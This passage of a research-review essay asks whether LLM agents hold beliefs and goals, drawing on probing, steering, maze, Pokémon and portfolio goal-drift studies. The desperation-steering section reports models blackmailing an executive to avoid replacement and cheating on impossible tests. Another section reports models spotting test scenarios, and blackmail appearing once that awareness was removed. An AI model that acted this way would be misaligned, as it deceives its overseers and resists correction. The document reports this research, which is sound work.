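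This is stronger evidence of influence than most of the work on stored lessons provides, but it doesn't separate the effect of a sentence's meaning from the effect of its individual words. A sentence in favour of going left presumably contains the word "left", and a model might go left just because of that word. "Left is not the correct move" would make a good control, because a model that still went left would be responding to the word rather than to what the sentence means. Okcu and colleagues describe neutral and supporting sentences as controls, but not a negated one. The forced choice is also somewhat artificial, because a model with room to continue might have noticed the mistake.

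Forced choices also showed how the model's preference changed during its undisturbed reasoning. Early on, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not much above the 0.25 of a random guess among four. By the final quarter, the average was 0.92. So the model had usually not chosen before it began to write, and its reasoning was not just a justification for a choice already made. But the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text explicitly stated the choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, typically by about 500 tokens, so someone reading along would think the agent was still deciding when it no longer was.

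That delay is evidence that the agent's judgments form in the activations and that its thinking is not simply the text. The text still helps form those judgments, since an added sentence can overturn even a firm preference. The agent may be most like someone who thinks by writing and often knows the conclusion before reaching the end of the page.

Of 682 changes in the model's preference, only 14 came with a change in whether any of its six reports about the maze, on matters like which cells were walls, was correct. This is weak evidence that the model's beliefs had little to do with its actions, because the whole maze was visible in the prompt and there was little for it to find out. A chess player also changes her mind about a move many times without changing her beliefs about where the pieces are. An agent that has to discover its surroundings, as the residents of Smallville do, would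 be a better test.

### Looking for tea in Pokémon

The effect of a false note is easiest to see when an agent runs for a long time. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that takes many hours to finish. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants tea instead. The original has no tea, but the model several times concluded that it needed some, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

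In its account, Google calls the worst form of this problem "context poisoning". The agent's scaffold kept a summary of the game and a list of goals in the prompt. When false statements entered these in several places, they could take a very long time to undo, and the model pursued impossible or irrelevant goals. One plan was to walk into a house and out again to try to make a guard move. At other times the agent deliberately let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would return it to the nearest Pokémon Center, at the cost of half its money, instead of trying to walk out.

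For an interpretationist, this is a very clear case of belief, because the agent's wandering makes sense if it thought that the guard wanted tea, and nothing actually in the game explains it. It is also a case of misrepresentation, since nothing in the game could have made the search succeed. It seems unlike ordinary belief in that the agent learned so little from its failures. People cling to mistakes too, but a person who had searched for hours would probably begin to doubt that there was any tea. Any doubts the agent wrote had to outweigh a summary and a list of goals that went back into the prompt at every step, and the old error was presumably in the prompt each time the model wrote a new summary.

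Since this was an observation and not an experiment, it doesn't settle whether the stored text was the belief or only a symptom of it. The idea of the tea came from the model's weights, which encoded facts about the remakes. If someone had deleted every mention of tea from the notes and the agent had still looked for it, the mistake would have been in the network all along. Google's account describes no such deletion. In a second run, the model was prompted to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several errors of this kind. That suggests the errors kept coming from the weights, although the instruction may also have kept the model from using some knowledge that would have helped.

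## Whether states inside the network carry the goal and the plan

The Pokémon agent's search for tea might have come from its notes or from the network, and its behaviour alone couldn't show which. To find out what the network contributes, researchers have to read the activations and then change them.

### Reading activations and changing them

Let h be the list of numbers that one layer holds for one token. To train a probe, researchers collect many such lists and label each with a fact about the situation that produced it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in h for each possible label c and turns the sums into probabilities:

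P(c | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Training sets W and b, and researchers then test the probe on prompts it never received in training.

Steering changes h during a run. The experimenter chooses a direction v that goes with some concept, adds a multiple of it, and lets the rest of the network continue from there:

h → h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. If the model's behaviour changes as expected for that concept, the network probably uses that direction.

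A probe alone can't show whether states inside the network carry the goal and the plan, because a network can carry information that it doesn't use for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations with a technique that lists the words they make a model more likely to write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named. When the passage was in Spanish, the technique found "Spanish" whatever the task. They then swapped the pattern for Spanish with the pattern for French. After the swap, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So the pattern was present during the continuation, but the model didn't need it to write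 Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages.

The technique can also miss information that the network uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so something in the network must have tracked their length. But no numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping the patterns that represent numbers didn't move the line breaks.

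### A maze with nothing hidden

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined probes with tests of behaviour. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, the same model Okcu and colleagues used in their maze, and moved through square grids with sides of 7 to 15 cells. The prompt contained the whole grid in characters, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall, and an instruction to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model answered with one move: up, down, left or right. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, which ranged from open floors to mazes without loops, and ran the agent ten times on each grid.

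A standard search algorithm found the best moves from every cell. The agent chose one of these moves 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always chose an optimal move on open floors, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes.

Failures like these could mean that an agent isn't pursuing the goal or that it can't reach it. The researchers therefore also altered the grids without making them harder, by rotating them, reflecting them, exchanging rows and columns, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference across 300 pairs of grids. This is some evidence that the agent was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout. But if starts and goals are placed at random, an agent that tends to drift right would gain on some reflected grids what it lost on others, so the tendency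 wouldn't show up in the averages.

Keys had a clearer effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. But only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and the 75% is hard to interpret without knowing the layout. If the key and the goal are on opposite sides of the agent, almost any wrong move is towards the key.

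In a third set of grids, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when the key was present and 75.5% when it was absent. With 100 pairs of runs, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training text, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. That would resemble the Pokémon agent's mistake about the tea. But the prompt may also have contributed, because it stated, under the word "Important", that the agent must pick up the key before it could open the door. An agent that applied this instruction where there was no door would behave much like one that was drawn to keys.

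### The map that the probe found

An agent that heads for the wrong cell may still be pursuing its goal if it is wrong about where the goal is. To check this, Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the agent's own map of the grid. They took activations from the last three tokens before the model began to reason. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and it classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a map.

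A probe with a hidden layer classified about 70% of cells correctly. On grids of side 11 it scored 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers give no chance level. Guessing evenly among five labels would score 20%, but that is too low a baseline because the probe is given the coordinates. In the example grids in the prompts, the outer ring is always wall. On a grid of side 11, that ring makes up 40 of the 121 cells, and a probe could label all of them from their coordinates alone.

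The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence. The probe tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal. But its best guess was on average less than two steps from the true cell, even on the largest grids, where two random interior cells are on average between eight and nine steps apart. So the activations carried rough information about where the goal was. The map's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had written its reasoning.

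The agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time. About 87% were optimal on the real grid, averaging the paper's figures over the five grid sizes. The real grid therefore predicted the agent's moves better than the map that was supposed to represent its beliefs, so the 82.5% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem that the agent acted on that map.

The mistakes are more informative. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, as one would expect from an agent that pursues the goal with an imprecise idea of its position. But 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the map, depending on grid size, were right on the real grid, so the network evidently had information that the probe missed. There is also no chance level to compare the 57.9% with, which matters because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on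 an open floor.

Because the decoded maps were blurry, the researchers also considered up to ten likely positions for the agent and the goal. More of the moves then fitted the decoded maps than the real grid, but a longer list of positions makes any move more likely to fit, so this result adds little evidence.

Even a perfect map would show only that the network represents where G is. An agent told to avoid G would need the same map. To identify a goal, a probe would have to find something that differs between an agent seeking G and one avoiding it, and this experiment had no agent that was avoiding G.

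### Reading ten moves at once

A plan would come closer to a goal than a map does, because the agent that avoids G would plan different moves. Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict up to ten of the agent's moves from activations before the first one. The probe produced all its predictions at once, so it couldn't work out the fourth move from its own guess at the third. They scored it by how often the first N predictions were all correct:

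prefix accuracy = P(â₁ = a₁, …, â_N = a_N)

Random guessing among four moves gives 0.25^N.

The researchers' best probe predicted the first move 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. The later activations also gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves. The earlier ones were better for five or more moves, and from them the probe predicted 7.3% of five-move sequences and 3.8% of seven-move sequences entirely correctly. They conclude that the reasoning shifts the network's activity towards the next move and away from the longer plan.

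There is good evidence that the network's states carry information about the next move, but weaker evidence that they carry a plan of several moves. The probe predicted five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, but that is only about 22 of the 300 test runs. Paths to a goal also often have long straight stretches, so a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal could predict "right" five times and often be correct.

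The probe might also have been solving the maze itself. To test this, the researchers compared probes with one, two and four layers, and the largest did not do best overall. This is some evidence against that possibility, although a large probe trained on only 3,000 runs may have overfit.

Each move also came from a new prompt, which contained the current grid but no record of earlier moves, so any plan in the activations was lost after each move and the model had to form it again. The probe could predict later moves because later calls received nearly the same grid, not because the agent had kept an intention. Klaus's plan for the afternoon lasts longer because it is stored in his file.

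### Copying one run into another

Arghal and colleagues intervened on the activations. They ran the model on pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal on both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying activations from a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens for the cells that differed. Copying them from every layer at once changed it, but only at the tokens for the grid or at the token just before the answer.

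Copying every layer at the grid's tokens replaces everything the network has computed there, which is much like typing a different grid into the prompt. Doing the same just before the answer comes close to replacing the answer. Neither result shows that the network used the particular map the probe had found. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and say the causal link has yet to be established.

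The published results come only from fully visible grids, chosen so that memory and uncertainty would not complicate them. In an earlier version, fog hid every cell until the agent came within three cells of it. The model walked into walls and towards dead ends it had already seen, even with a record of its past moves in the prompt. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, didn't try to walk into walls but also backtracked needlessly, and its reasoning was nearly all about the next step. Newer models may cope better. In the visible grids, the agent never had to remember where the goal was, and nothing could change while it wasn't looking, so it could not make the mistake about the stove.

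### Swapping a spider for an ant

Earlier work on Othello-GPT provided the kind of causal evidence that the grid experiments lack. Editing the network's representation of the board changed its moves to match. According to Arghal and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear probe could also read the board. Othello-GPT was a small network trained on a single game, but Gurnee and colleagues report similar interventions on Claude models, which people use for everyday work.

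Their technique measures how a small change in h affects the network's last layer, at the current token and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

The network has a fixed table that turns its last layer into scores for words. Combining J with this table gives each word a direction v, and moving h along v makes the model more likely to write that word, now or later. The averaging helps exclude patterns that happen to lead to the word in one context but mean something else in others. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how far h extends along each concept's direction and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of h unchanged.

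When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without writing "spider", but the word can be read from its middle layers. When the internal pattern for spider is swapped for the one for ant, the model answers 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping concepts such as spider and ant took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the network identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. This counts against the alternative explanation that the pattern for spider already contains some of the pattern for 8, so that the swap changes the answer directly.

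The same technique can change a plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) had reported that a model writing verse picks its rhyme before it writes the words leading up to it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and could read "fight" in its internal states at the start of the next line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". When they replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended with "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so the network was using a representation of a later word to choose an earlier one. This is one couplet, and the plan covers only a few words, but it fits the ordinary idea of a plan better than anything the grid experiments found.

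In another example, the prompt gave a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" could be read from its internal states in the happy version, and words such as "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the patterns for these words reversed the model's choice in both versions.

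Swaps often fail, though. In a larger test, the researchers used the same swap for several questions, such as replacing France with China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. If the network uses one representation of the country for all these questions, one swap should change all the answers. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 trials succeeded, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. The successes partly answer the objection that a representation counts only for one task, but evidently either many of the model's concepts aren't unified in this way or the technique doesn't capture them.

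The researchers also removed the ten strongest of these patterns at each token. Under the strongest version of this removal, the model failed nearly all the questions that required an unspoken step, such as the one about the spider, but it still did well on multiple-choice tests and at judging the sentiment of a text. Anthropic calls this a loss of the model's "higher-order cognitive functions", which is too sweeping. The model did much better at mathematical word problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. A written step can apparently replace an internal one. An agent might therefore use a fact about a party from its text if the model has written the fact down, and from its activations if it hasn't.

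Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude because its weights are private. But *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Desperation and cheating

Emotion affects what people will do to reach their goals. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction for each emotion, including "desperate" and "calm".

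To check that these directions reflected meaning and not just wording, the researchers used sentences such as one where a user reports taking a certain number of milligrams of Tylenol for back pain. When they changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, the readings changed too.

The researchers then steered the model while it acted as an agent. In one scenario, it was an email assistant that learned a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, it had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. The model could pass the tests only by using a trick that would give wrong answers on some other lists. A steering strength of 0.05 means the change was 5% of the typical size of h.

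| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More desperate (+0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| Less desperate (−0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| More calm (+0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Less calm (−0.05) | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model, because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. Across seven impossible programming tasks, raising the strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the cheating rate from about 5% to about 70%.

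Sofroniew and colleagues describe a model that, when steered towards desperation, cheated on the sum without any visible sign of emotion in its writing. Someone who looked for the agent's motives in its written reasoning would have missed one of the causes of its cheating. This is a serious problem for the view that an agent's psychology consists only of its stored and written sentences.

But desperation isn't a goal, because steering changed how far the agent would go while its task stayed the same. Another experiment came closer to changing what the model wanted. The model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating. Steering towards "blissful" while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points. On the usual scale, this turns an even choice into one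 that favours the activity about 77% of the time. Steering towards "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points. However, the model only stated its preferences and didn't do any of the activities.

These patterns also don't last the way a mood or a goal does. They mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing at that point, including other people's emotions in a conversation. The researchers found no persistent activity representing the assistant's own emotional state, though the model can refer back to earlier tokens through attention. The directions came from stories about characters and also affected the assistant, which fits the view that the assistant is a character built from what the network learned about people.

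### Whether these states can be wrong

Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use and possible error. The cell probes mainly provide evidence of information, and the swaps and steering provide evidence of use as well. Possible error is harder to establish because it requires a case where the network's state is mistaken and the agent acts on the mistake. The moves that were wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map could be such cases, if the network used that map.

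Changing spider to ant deliberately makes the network misrepresent which animal spins webs, and its answer fits the error. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with a model's assessment of its own situation. In a blackmail scenario much like the one above, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were readable in Sonnet 4.5's activations, accurately, since the researchers had invented the scenario. When they removed these patterns and a number of related ones, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model had not attempted blackmail in any of 180 runs before the removal, but it did so in 13 afterwards, and its reasoning treated the shutdown as real.

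This looks a lot like replacing a true belief with a false one that affects what the agent does. The effect on blackmail was small because the model usually still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong. But an agent with other values would be expected to refuse even if it was fooled about the situation.

The technique produces a list of words rather than a proposition. As the model processed the emails, the list included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but these words don't show whether the model was planning to use leverage or only noticing that someone could. Chalmers raised this problem with the example of "kill" and "humans". Interventions partly address it by showing what the model does when researchers change a word, but they still have to infer the rest of the proposition from the context.

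### From Klaus's note to the cafe

None of these experiments followed one goal from a stored sentence, through the activations, to an action. The experiment with the choice between A and B came closest, because a sentence in the prompt led to a strategy that could be read from the activations, and changing that strategy reversed the choice. But the researchers wrote the sentence, everything happened in one call to the model, and the action was a single letter. In the grid experiments, the goal was visible in every prompt. The blackmail experiments changed the agent's emotional state or its view of the situation, not its goal.

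Klaus would make a better test. Suppose, as before, that he leaves the library shortly before five in 90% of runs when his note gives the party as five, and in 5% when it gives seven. Let m be the first note, m′ the second and a the action of leaving. An experimenter could keep the note that says seven but swap the pattern for seven with the one for five in the activations, and then calculate how much of the note's effect the swap restores:

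share restored = [P(a | m′, swap) − P(a | m′)] / [P(a | m) − P(a | m′)]

If Klaus now left before five in 70% of runs (an invented figure), the share would be 0.65/0.85, or about 76%. The swap would have to be narrow, because replacing all the activations would restore the whole effect no matter what they represented, just as copying every layer did in the grids.

The experimenter should also make the swap in separate model calls, such as the one that plans Klaus's afternoon and the one that writes what he says to Maria. If only his conversation changed, the pattern would look like part of a sentence he was about to say rather than a belief about the party. If both changed, Klaus might tell Maria to come at five, and the scaffold would store the wrong time in her memory stream, where it could affect her long after the swaps ended.

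## Whether agents keep goals stably enough to be said to have them

An agent can act on a goal once without having it in any lasting way. If Isabella wants a party, the same desire should explain why she invites a customer in the morning and orders decorations in the afternoon. If she lost that desire whenever the conversation changed topic, saying that she wants a party would help us predict her behavior no better than saying that her prompt mentions one. People drop goals too, but often for a reason, such as learning what they would have to give up for them. A test of stability therefore has to examine both whether an agent's goal changes and why.

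### How well a goal predicts behaviour

For Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. To score the hypothesis that it wants cheese, they give cheese a utility U of 1 and no cheese a utility of −1. They then imagine mice that pursue this utility more or less reliably:

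P_β(move) = exp(β × U(move)) / Σ exp(β × U(each possible move))

A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and a mouse with a very high β almost always gets the cheese. The score is how much better the best-fitting imaginary mouse predicts the real one than random guessing among n moves does:

score = max over β of E[log P_β(move) − log(1/n)]

The best fit is β = log 2, which makes the imaginary mouse choose correctly 80% of the time. The score is then (0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because always failing is as unlikely to happen by accident as always succeeding.

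The result depends on which outcomes the researchers measure. An agent that always writes "hello" fits the goal of writing "hello" perfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model against its own text. For Isabella, the number of guests at the cafe would be a better measure.

The score also covers only the situations in which someone has observed the agent. A supposed goal may predict the agent's behavior well in those situations because it happens to coincide with the real goal there, but fail in others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest changing the system's circumstances to tell the two goals apart, but leave this to future work.

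### Failing and not trying

A mouse with a blocked nose might reach the cheese only 80% of the time, and so might a mouse that didn't much care. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these cases by comparing an agent with its own abilities:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R_actual is the agent's average result, and R_random is the result of choosing at random. R_able is the expected result if the agent fully used the abilities it shows on smaller, separate tasks.

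In one of their tasks, the agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. In this invented example, two agents build equally tall towers:

| Agent | R_random | R_actual | R_able | GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures badly | 15 cm | 16 cm | 16 cm | 1.0 |
| Measures well but seldom | 15 cm | 16 cm | 17 cm | 0.5 |

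The first agent estimates block heights poorly even when that is its only task, so it is doing all it can. The second agent estimates them accurately when that is its only task, but takes too few measurements when it also has to build a tower.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from early 2025. They recorded each model's errors when it only had to estimate a height, then simulated 10,000 towers chosen with similar errors to find R_able, the result expected if the model fully used its abilities. Most models did worse than this. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed".

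The models ranked in roughly the same order across four block-building tasks, which is some evidence of a lasting disposition to put effort into whatever task the prompt sets. But an agent could have that disposition without keeping any particular goal for long. A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measuring, much as a person's wish to save energy competes with their other aims. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what it could have built.

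### Thirty quarters at Apex Capital

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep an assigned goal by having them manage a portfolio for an invented firm called Apex Capital. The system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the agent had to choose between stocks that served its assigned goal and stocks that served the other. News articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch.

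The researchers compared φ, the share of its available budget that an agent put into stocks that fitted its goal, with and without this pressure:

drift = max(0, φ_without − φ_with)

If the share fell from 80% to 60%, drift was 0.2. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift after 30 quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent that this was its "one and only goal", nearly eliminated drift.

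An agent that drifts from its assigned goal may still be pursuing a different goal consistently. Arike and colleagues found that messages pushing an agent away from its assigned goal worked best when they appealed to aims such as helpfulness, for instance by explaining how higher profits would help a pension fund. An agent that gives way to such a message might have a stable goal of helping people, acquired in training, that outweighs the goal in its prompt. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) lists the model's values among the likely causes of drift in programming agents, along with outside pressure and accumulated context.

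Steady behaviour can also be misleading evidence of a stable goal. In a harder test, agents whose main goal was to cut emissions had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target, then return to their main goal. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted from the main goal, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit, although under the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents kept to their goal in the easier test partly by copying their own earlier actions, which stops working when the right action changes.

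They checked this by replacing the profit-seeking phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so the length of the context alone didn't explain it. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with a nonsense sentence, drift grew with the number of repetitions. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, though, an agent that buys low-emission stocks for thirty quarters may have a habit rather than a goal. Psychologists distinguish the two by making an outcome less valuable and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

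### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models didn't drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, although it was in the system prompt throughout. All the models continued the same transcript, so the results might differ with another. In a hospital simulation, where agents had to put insured patients first in the queue, nearly all the models returned to the assigned goal after a similar takeover.

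Some of the apparent drift was probably misunderstanding of the instructions, because GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explained that it had to reinvest its existing holdings as well as its new budget. A person who misread an instruction this way would still have the goal.

In another experiment, each model sought profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch. With extended reasoning, Claude usually switched. Menon and colleagues treat the failure to switch as drift, but these agents kept their old aim even after the researchers removed it from their instructions. If an agent's desires are the sentences in its prompt, the agents stopped wanting profit when the prompt changed and then acted against their new desire. An interpretationist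 could more naturally say that they still wanted profit.

### Reminders and whose goal it is

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift in long conversations tends to level off instead of growing without limit, and that reminding the model of its goal reduces it. But a goal can be in the context without having much effect, as it was for the agents that took over from GPT-4o mini. The timing of a reminder seems to matter. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a separate memory agent that decides when to remind the acting agent. This worked better than just making stored notes available or retrieving them in the usual way.

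Someone who sets an alarm to remind them of a party still wants to go. Similarly, if the scaffold puts Isabella's plan back into her prompt and the model works out how to act on it, the combined system can have the goal, with the scaffold as part of how it remembers.

The case is different if something else corrects the agent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training an outside agent to detect drift and intervene, because each step of the drift can look reasonable by itself. If such a supervisor kept Isabella pursuing her goal, an explanation of her persistence would have to mention the supervisor's assessment of her behaviour. That would count against the goal being hers under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's marionette condition. An experimenter could give the supervisor and the acting agent different aims and see which one the behaviour followed.

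A stored aim can also be too persistent. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, put preferences such as cost-consciousness into agents' memories and gave them tasks where the preferences didn't apply. The preferences worsened the settings that agents chose for their tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. A person who likes to save money can still decide to pay for good brakes. An agent that can't make such exceptions has a persistent aim, but not one that closely resembles what we would ordinarily call a desire.

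### Utilities fitted to choices

The goals in these experiments came from prompts. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that models also have preferences of their own, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

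P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A good fit requires choices that are mostly *transitive*, meaning that a model that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and were more accurate for larger models. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

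This is good evidence that the choices aren't arbitrary. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. But it also describes a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. A model might consistently say it prefers one outcome and still not work any harder to bring it about.

The order of the options can also affect a model's answer, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the results. A model that always answered "A" would then appear indifferent between the two outcomes. That is a reasonable description of a model with no preference, but it means that a model's utilities can appear coherent even when its answers depend on position.

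### When the context or the question changes

*Utility Engineering* treats utilities as stable properties of a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) disputes this, reporting that a model ranks countries differently depending on its deployment context. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) objects that researchers can always fit some utility function to a set of choices, and that the tests in *Utility Engineering* stay within a fixed set of outcomes. Predicting held-out choices partly answers the first objection, because a meaningless fit would predict them badly, but it doesn't answer the second, because the held-out questions involve the same outcomes in the same format. *Incoherent Values?* also found that the incoherence was concentrated in certain kinds of values, whereas random noise would have affected all of them.

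Some choices don't fit a single set of utilities. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o favoured tradition over conformity 70% of the time and conformity over stimulation 80% of the time. With equal variances, the formula above predicts they would favour tradition over stimulation about 91% of the time. Instead, they split evenly between the two, which the formula can't explain with any choice of variances.

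*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may contain several orderings, each coherent by itself. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

A > B > C  B > C > A  C > A > B

If a model picks with equal probability among the preference orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its overall preferences are then circular, although none of the orderings is. Mixtures of this kind often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering. This fits the view that a model plays many characters, since each character could have stable preferences even if the model as a whole didn't.

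People's choices also shift with wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that most people prefer a programme certain to save 200 of 600 lives to a gamble with the same average result, but prefer the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. As with beliefs, such shifts don't by themselves rule out desires. But people who answer the two questions differently usually still have many aims that don't depend on wording, such as getting home for dinner. The comparison supports the claim that language agents have goals only if they, too, have many aims that survive a change of wording.

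### Which cheese the mouse wants

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively, even in an agent that behaves consistently. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Whatever conditions define a proposed goal, one can always add another that the mouse's behaviour so far also satisfies. Goals are also underspecified. If the goal is to obtain cheese, it is unclear whether cream cheese would do, or whether legal ownership would count as obtaining it.

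One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. They rewarded an agent for reaching any square in a goal region, then enlarged the region. The agent still went to the nearest squares, so its behaviour looked more strongly directed at those few squares than at the whole region that earned the reward.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network doesn't remove the difficulty. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. However, their result is weak evidence against probes that read a single network's activations as it runs, as Arghal and colleagues' probes did.

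Researchers who measure goals can reply that they never claimed to find a hidden essence. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the evidence that certain variables provide about a system's goals, and Arike and colleagues say they make no claims about what happens inside their agents. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as heuristics if researchers state their assumptions. The objection also applies to people. A friend who throws a party may want company, praise or the party itself, and may not know which, but we still explain a lot by saying that she wanted a party.

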